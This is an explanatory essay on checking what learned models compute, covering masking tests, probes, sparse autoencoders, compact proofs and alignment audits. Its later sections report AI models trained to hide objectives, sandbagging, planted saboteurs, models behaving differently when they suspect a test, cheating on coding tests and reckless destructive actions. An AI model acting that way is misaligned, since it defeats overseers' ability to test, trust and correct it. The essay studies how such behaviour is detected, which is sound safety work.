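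For the X-ray tool, the hospital would start with heatmaps of a few hundred images, including some with markers and some from each machine. If the heatmaps highlight the marker, the testers mask it and count how many flags change, as the contract's third requirement already demands. They then mask random patches of the same size as a control. If masking the marker doesn't change the flags, the heatmap was a false alarm, like those for the models that ignored the hospital tag.

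Masking one cue at a time can miss a shortcut when either of two cues is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a model's score is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, where *a* is 1 if the bedside marker is present and *b* is 1 if the hospital's initials are. An image with both scores 1. Masking either the marker or the initials leaves the score at 1, so the two tests suggest that the model relies on neither. Integrated gradients gives each of them 0.5. A tester who sees both highlighted would think of masking them together, which would drop the score to 0.

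This approach still depends on someone suspecting the right thing, and it doesn't show whether the tool helps patients. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) connects verification with evidence that a model's behaviour comes from its intended design, and validation with evidence that it stays reliable in use. By this distinction, the masking test can help verify the tool by showing that it doesn't depend on the marker, but the hospital still needs the trial in alternating weeks to find out whether patients get antibiotics sooner.

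## Inspecting a model's internals to check what it computes

Masking a marker shows how the X-ray tool responds to one change in the images its testers have, but not how it would respond to a kind of image that nobody has collected. A reviewer could check how the painkiller program handles untested doses by reading the line that compares the dose with 4 grams, because that line applies to every dose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do something similar for learned models by studying a network's weights and intermediate results to work out the steps it carries out.

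Knowing how a model computes its output can help us predict what it will do on inputs that nobody tested. Suppose a developer could show that the X-ray tool's score is a sum of six measurements of the lungs, and that none of them depends on the edge of the image. Then no marker at the edge could change whether the tool flags an X-ray, even a marker that a hospital introduces next year. So far, researchers have explained only very small models this completely.

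### Probes, features and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. A large language model produces thousands of them for each token at each layer.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Researchers train the probe on examples with and without some concept, such as prompts that do and don't ask for help with a crime.

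A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. For example, a toy X-ray model might have two activations, *a*₁ for the strength of a shadow in the lungs and *a*₂ for the presence of a bedside marker. If the model's score is *a*₁, a probe can detect the marker perfectly from *a*₂ even though the marker never affects the score.

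A probe can also learn the wrong concept. In the archive where the marker matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, a probe meant to detect pneumonia could rely on *a*₂, the same shortcut a full model can learn.

To find out whether a model uses an activation, researchers change the activation, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the output changes. They can set the activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value from another input (patching), or add a fixed list of numbers to several activations to push them towards a concept (steering). In the toy model, setting *a*₂ to zero leaves every score the same, which correctly indicates that the model doesn't use *a*₂ to compute the scores.

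These causal interventions have problems of their own. An activation of zero may never occur in normal operation, so the model's response to it may mean little. Components can also cancel out. If the score is *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₃, and both *a*₂ and *a*₃ are 1 when the marker is present, removing either one changes the score. Both look essential, yet removing them together changes nothing. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a similar example to show how a search for a circuit can go wrong. (A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.)

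Researchers usually check a circuit on a limited set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits from standard methods could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to an image. Their method feeds the same input to the network and the circuit, and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. This gives a much stronger guarantee than testing individual inputs, but so far only for the kinds of vision model that verifiers can handle.

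Probes need labelled examples, so someone has to suspect a concept before looking for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to avoid this. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions *d* and approximates each list of activations *a* as

*a* ≈ *u*₁*d*₁ + *u*₂*d*₂ + *u*₃*d*₃ + …

with nearly all of the strengths *u* equal to zero. The directions are the learned features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which its strength is greatest. A feature that is strong on bedside X-rays might reveal the marker to someone who had never thought of it, but they would still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

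### Understanding that shortens a proof

Good names and pictures can make an explanation of a network look better than it is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test based on whether the explanation helps to prove something about the network with less computation.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. This method requires no understanding of how the model works, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs.

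The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. Each model has one attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. If the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the total weight. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest one. The order of the numbers has little effect. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

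Part of this description allows a shorter proof. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Because the head takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simpler versions must be right on the original. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power.

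Still shorter proofs use the rest of the description and assume the worst about anything it leaves out. These are the average results, with the computation needed for each proof:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | About 2 million |
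| The same, with cruder estimates of some sums | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The guarantee falls from one row to the next because each shorter proof has to allow for more errors that the model may never make, not because the models get worse. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that fitted the simple description of attention more closely. Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

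The 70% guarantee is mainly useful for testing the explanation, since a random sample of 10,000 inputs would estimate the models' accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation by the bound it supports and the computation it saves. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare competing explanations of networks that learn a kind of abstract algebra, and found that its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

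### Why these proofs don't scale

Errors that nobody can explain are the main obstacle. A simplified description of each part of a network is slightly wrong, and the proof has to assume that these small errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double any error it receives. After ten layers, the bound on the total is

0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23

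or about a thousand times the error from one layer. In the real network, most of the errors might cancel, but the proof can't use that without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case.

Their transformers also lacked multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between attention layers in larger language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied MLPs in networks that add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It points out that earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but either left the MLP as a black box or described it by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but compresses nothing.

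Someone also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on crosscoders, which are like SAEs but describe several layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a useful guarantee for individual MLP layers, but its errors were too large to give one for the whole model. The researchers reduced one source of error by training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in a single feature. Keeping only each neuron's strongest feature then preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

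### A model with a hidden objective

Nobody can yet write a compact proof for a large language model, so researchers instead search its internals for clues to follow up. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test how well this works. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and separate teams had to identify it.

Researchers trained a language model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then tried to find the objective. Three could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and all three found it. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model and had neither its weights nor its training data, did not.

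The teams that succeeded had access to the training data as well as the model's internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that success relied heavily on samples of that data. Because the game had only four teams, and access to the internals always came with access to the data, it can't show how much the internals contributed.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Many agents working in parallel, with another process to combine their findings, solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to solving it. One agent suspected from a model's internals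 that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water. Anthropic cautions that it both developed and tested the agents on this game, so they may succeed less often on other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, any one of which could count as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals, by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue.

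Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

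SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped a lot in one case. The agent found a planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI policy. Two tools without internal access did better, finding it in 15 of 16. In another case, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. Some of the shortfall may therefore be due to the agent, a relatively small model, rather than the SAEs.

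A newer tool turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. A description that loses too much information leads to a poor reconstruction. On an automated auditing test, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data, which had been so important in the original game. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so investigators need to check whether the descriptions are true.

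### Internal checks before release

Developers have started to use internals when they assess models for release, mainly to check whether good test behaviour depends on the model recognising a test. The usual method has four steps:

1. Find activations that differ between obvious tests and ordinary use.
2. Check whether they are also present when the model doesn't mention a test.
3. Suppress them while the model runs.
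4. Repeat the safety tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers both probing and suppression. As described earlier, the model misbehaved more when researchers weakened the relevant features. For Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic applied suppression to a wider set of tests, including automated audits, tests for deception and flattery, and a test of biological knowledge. The knowledge test is useful because a higher score under suppression would suggest that the model had been holding back, while a lower score could mean that the intervention had damaged it.

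Natural language autoencoders also revealed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. In Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in earlier Claude models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

The model in the earlier example suspected a test in 80% of test cases. It did harm in 1% of cases when it suspected a test and 5% when it didn't, so the measured rate was 1.8%. Suppressing this suspicion completely, with no side effects, would raise the rate to 5%. Halving the share of cases in which the model suspected a test would raise it to 3.4%. If the suppression failed altogether, the rate would stay at 1.8%, as it would for a model whose behaviour didn't depend on whether it suspected a test. An unchanged result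 is therefore reassuring only if other evidence shows that the suppression worked.

Steering can mislead too, because it may change more than the concept it is labelled with. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while negative emotions reduced them, which few people would have guessed from the labels. As a control, researchers can add random directions of the same strength, much as they mask random patches of an X-ray. If random directions make the model equally deceptive, the effect has little to do with recognising a test.

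Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal more about behaviour that tests have already found. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model's internals indicated it was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. If that is right, teaching the model what its users forbid may not be enough to prevent such actions.

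Outsiders can rarely repeat these checks because they don't have the weights. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model underestimates evaluation awareness, and that evaluators may agree because they share assumptions, since most are models from the same family. Natural language autoencoders raise a similar concern because both of their parts start as copies of the model under study. Other companies also seem to have a growing need for better checks. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Google's latest model and that its effect on the test results is unclear.

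### When learned features fail on new data

The strongest evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from a 2025 study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on them. They tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests to a language model. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on new data than a probe that used all the activations.

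The opposite happened when they trained both kinds of probe on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on prompts from other sources that used new tricks to get around the model's safeguards. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new ones.

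Training a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on held-out prompts from the original sources, so the approximation seemed to preserve nearly everything relevant. On the new prompts, AUROC fell by 0.048, about 27 times as much. A developer who validated the features only on prompts from the original sources would have missed most of this drop.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority after these and other negative results. But their best detector, a simple probe, also used the model's internals. The experiment is evidence against one way of dividing activations into concepts, and good evidence that a simple probe can be a useful monitor. It doesn't show what concept the probe learned. Smith and colleagues suggest it may capture a mixture of many concepts, which would make it hard to predict where the probe will fail.

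Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped one group of researchers find a fault in their data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the SAE probe with an ordinary probe, and the correction probably helped both. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find such patterns about as well with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they compared SAEs with a strong alternative.

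SAEs may also miss most of what a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A real model's true features are unknown, so this recovery rate can't be measured, but researchers can measure how much performance the extracted features preserve. In the story-writing model, the crosscoder's features preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. If the X-ray tool's developer searched a similarly incomplete dictionary for a marker feature and found none, the model could still be relying on the marker.

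### What partial evidence can add

Internal checks can provide useful clues even when their coverage is poor. The agent that suspected a preference for bottled water needed only one good hypothesis, which it could then confirm by asking an ordinary question. Internals can also reveal information missing from the output, such as signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something.

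The argument is reasonable, but it needs a fair comparison. In the sandbagging game, auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Several methods that use internals looked promising only after the auditors had learned which models these were. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

A better test would give two groups of auditors the same training data, time and tools for testing behaviour, but give only one group access to the models' internals. Neither group should know which models are faulty. Some models should have no faults, to measure false alarms, and some should have faults that arose naturally in training, because planted faults may be easier to find. The test would need nearly 400 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to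 60% in the share of faults found. AuditBench has many runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so they are not all independent.

Existing tests of whole audits are much smaller. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained as saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless ones. A method that catches 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The three models also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

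The X-ray tool's developer could run a version of the better test cheaply, since image classifiers cost far less to train than large language models. One team could train several hundred small classifiers, some on sound data and others on data with different shortcuts, such as a marker, a change in sharpness or a scanner's typical contrast. Auditors who didn't know the shortcuts would then try to find them, half with access to activations and half with only the images and the flags. If both groups found the same faults, the developer could use the money meant for internal checks to get X-rays from more hospitals instead.
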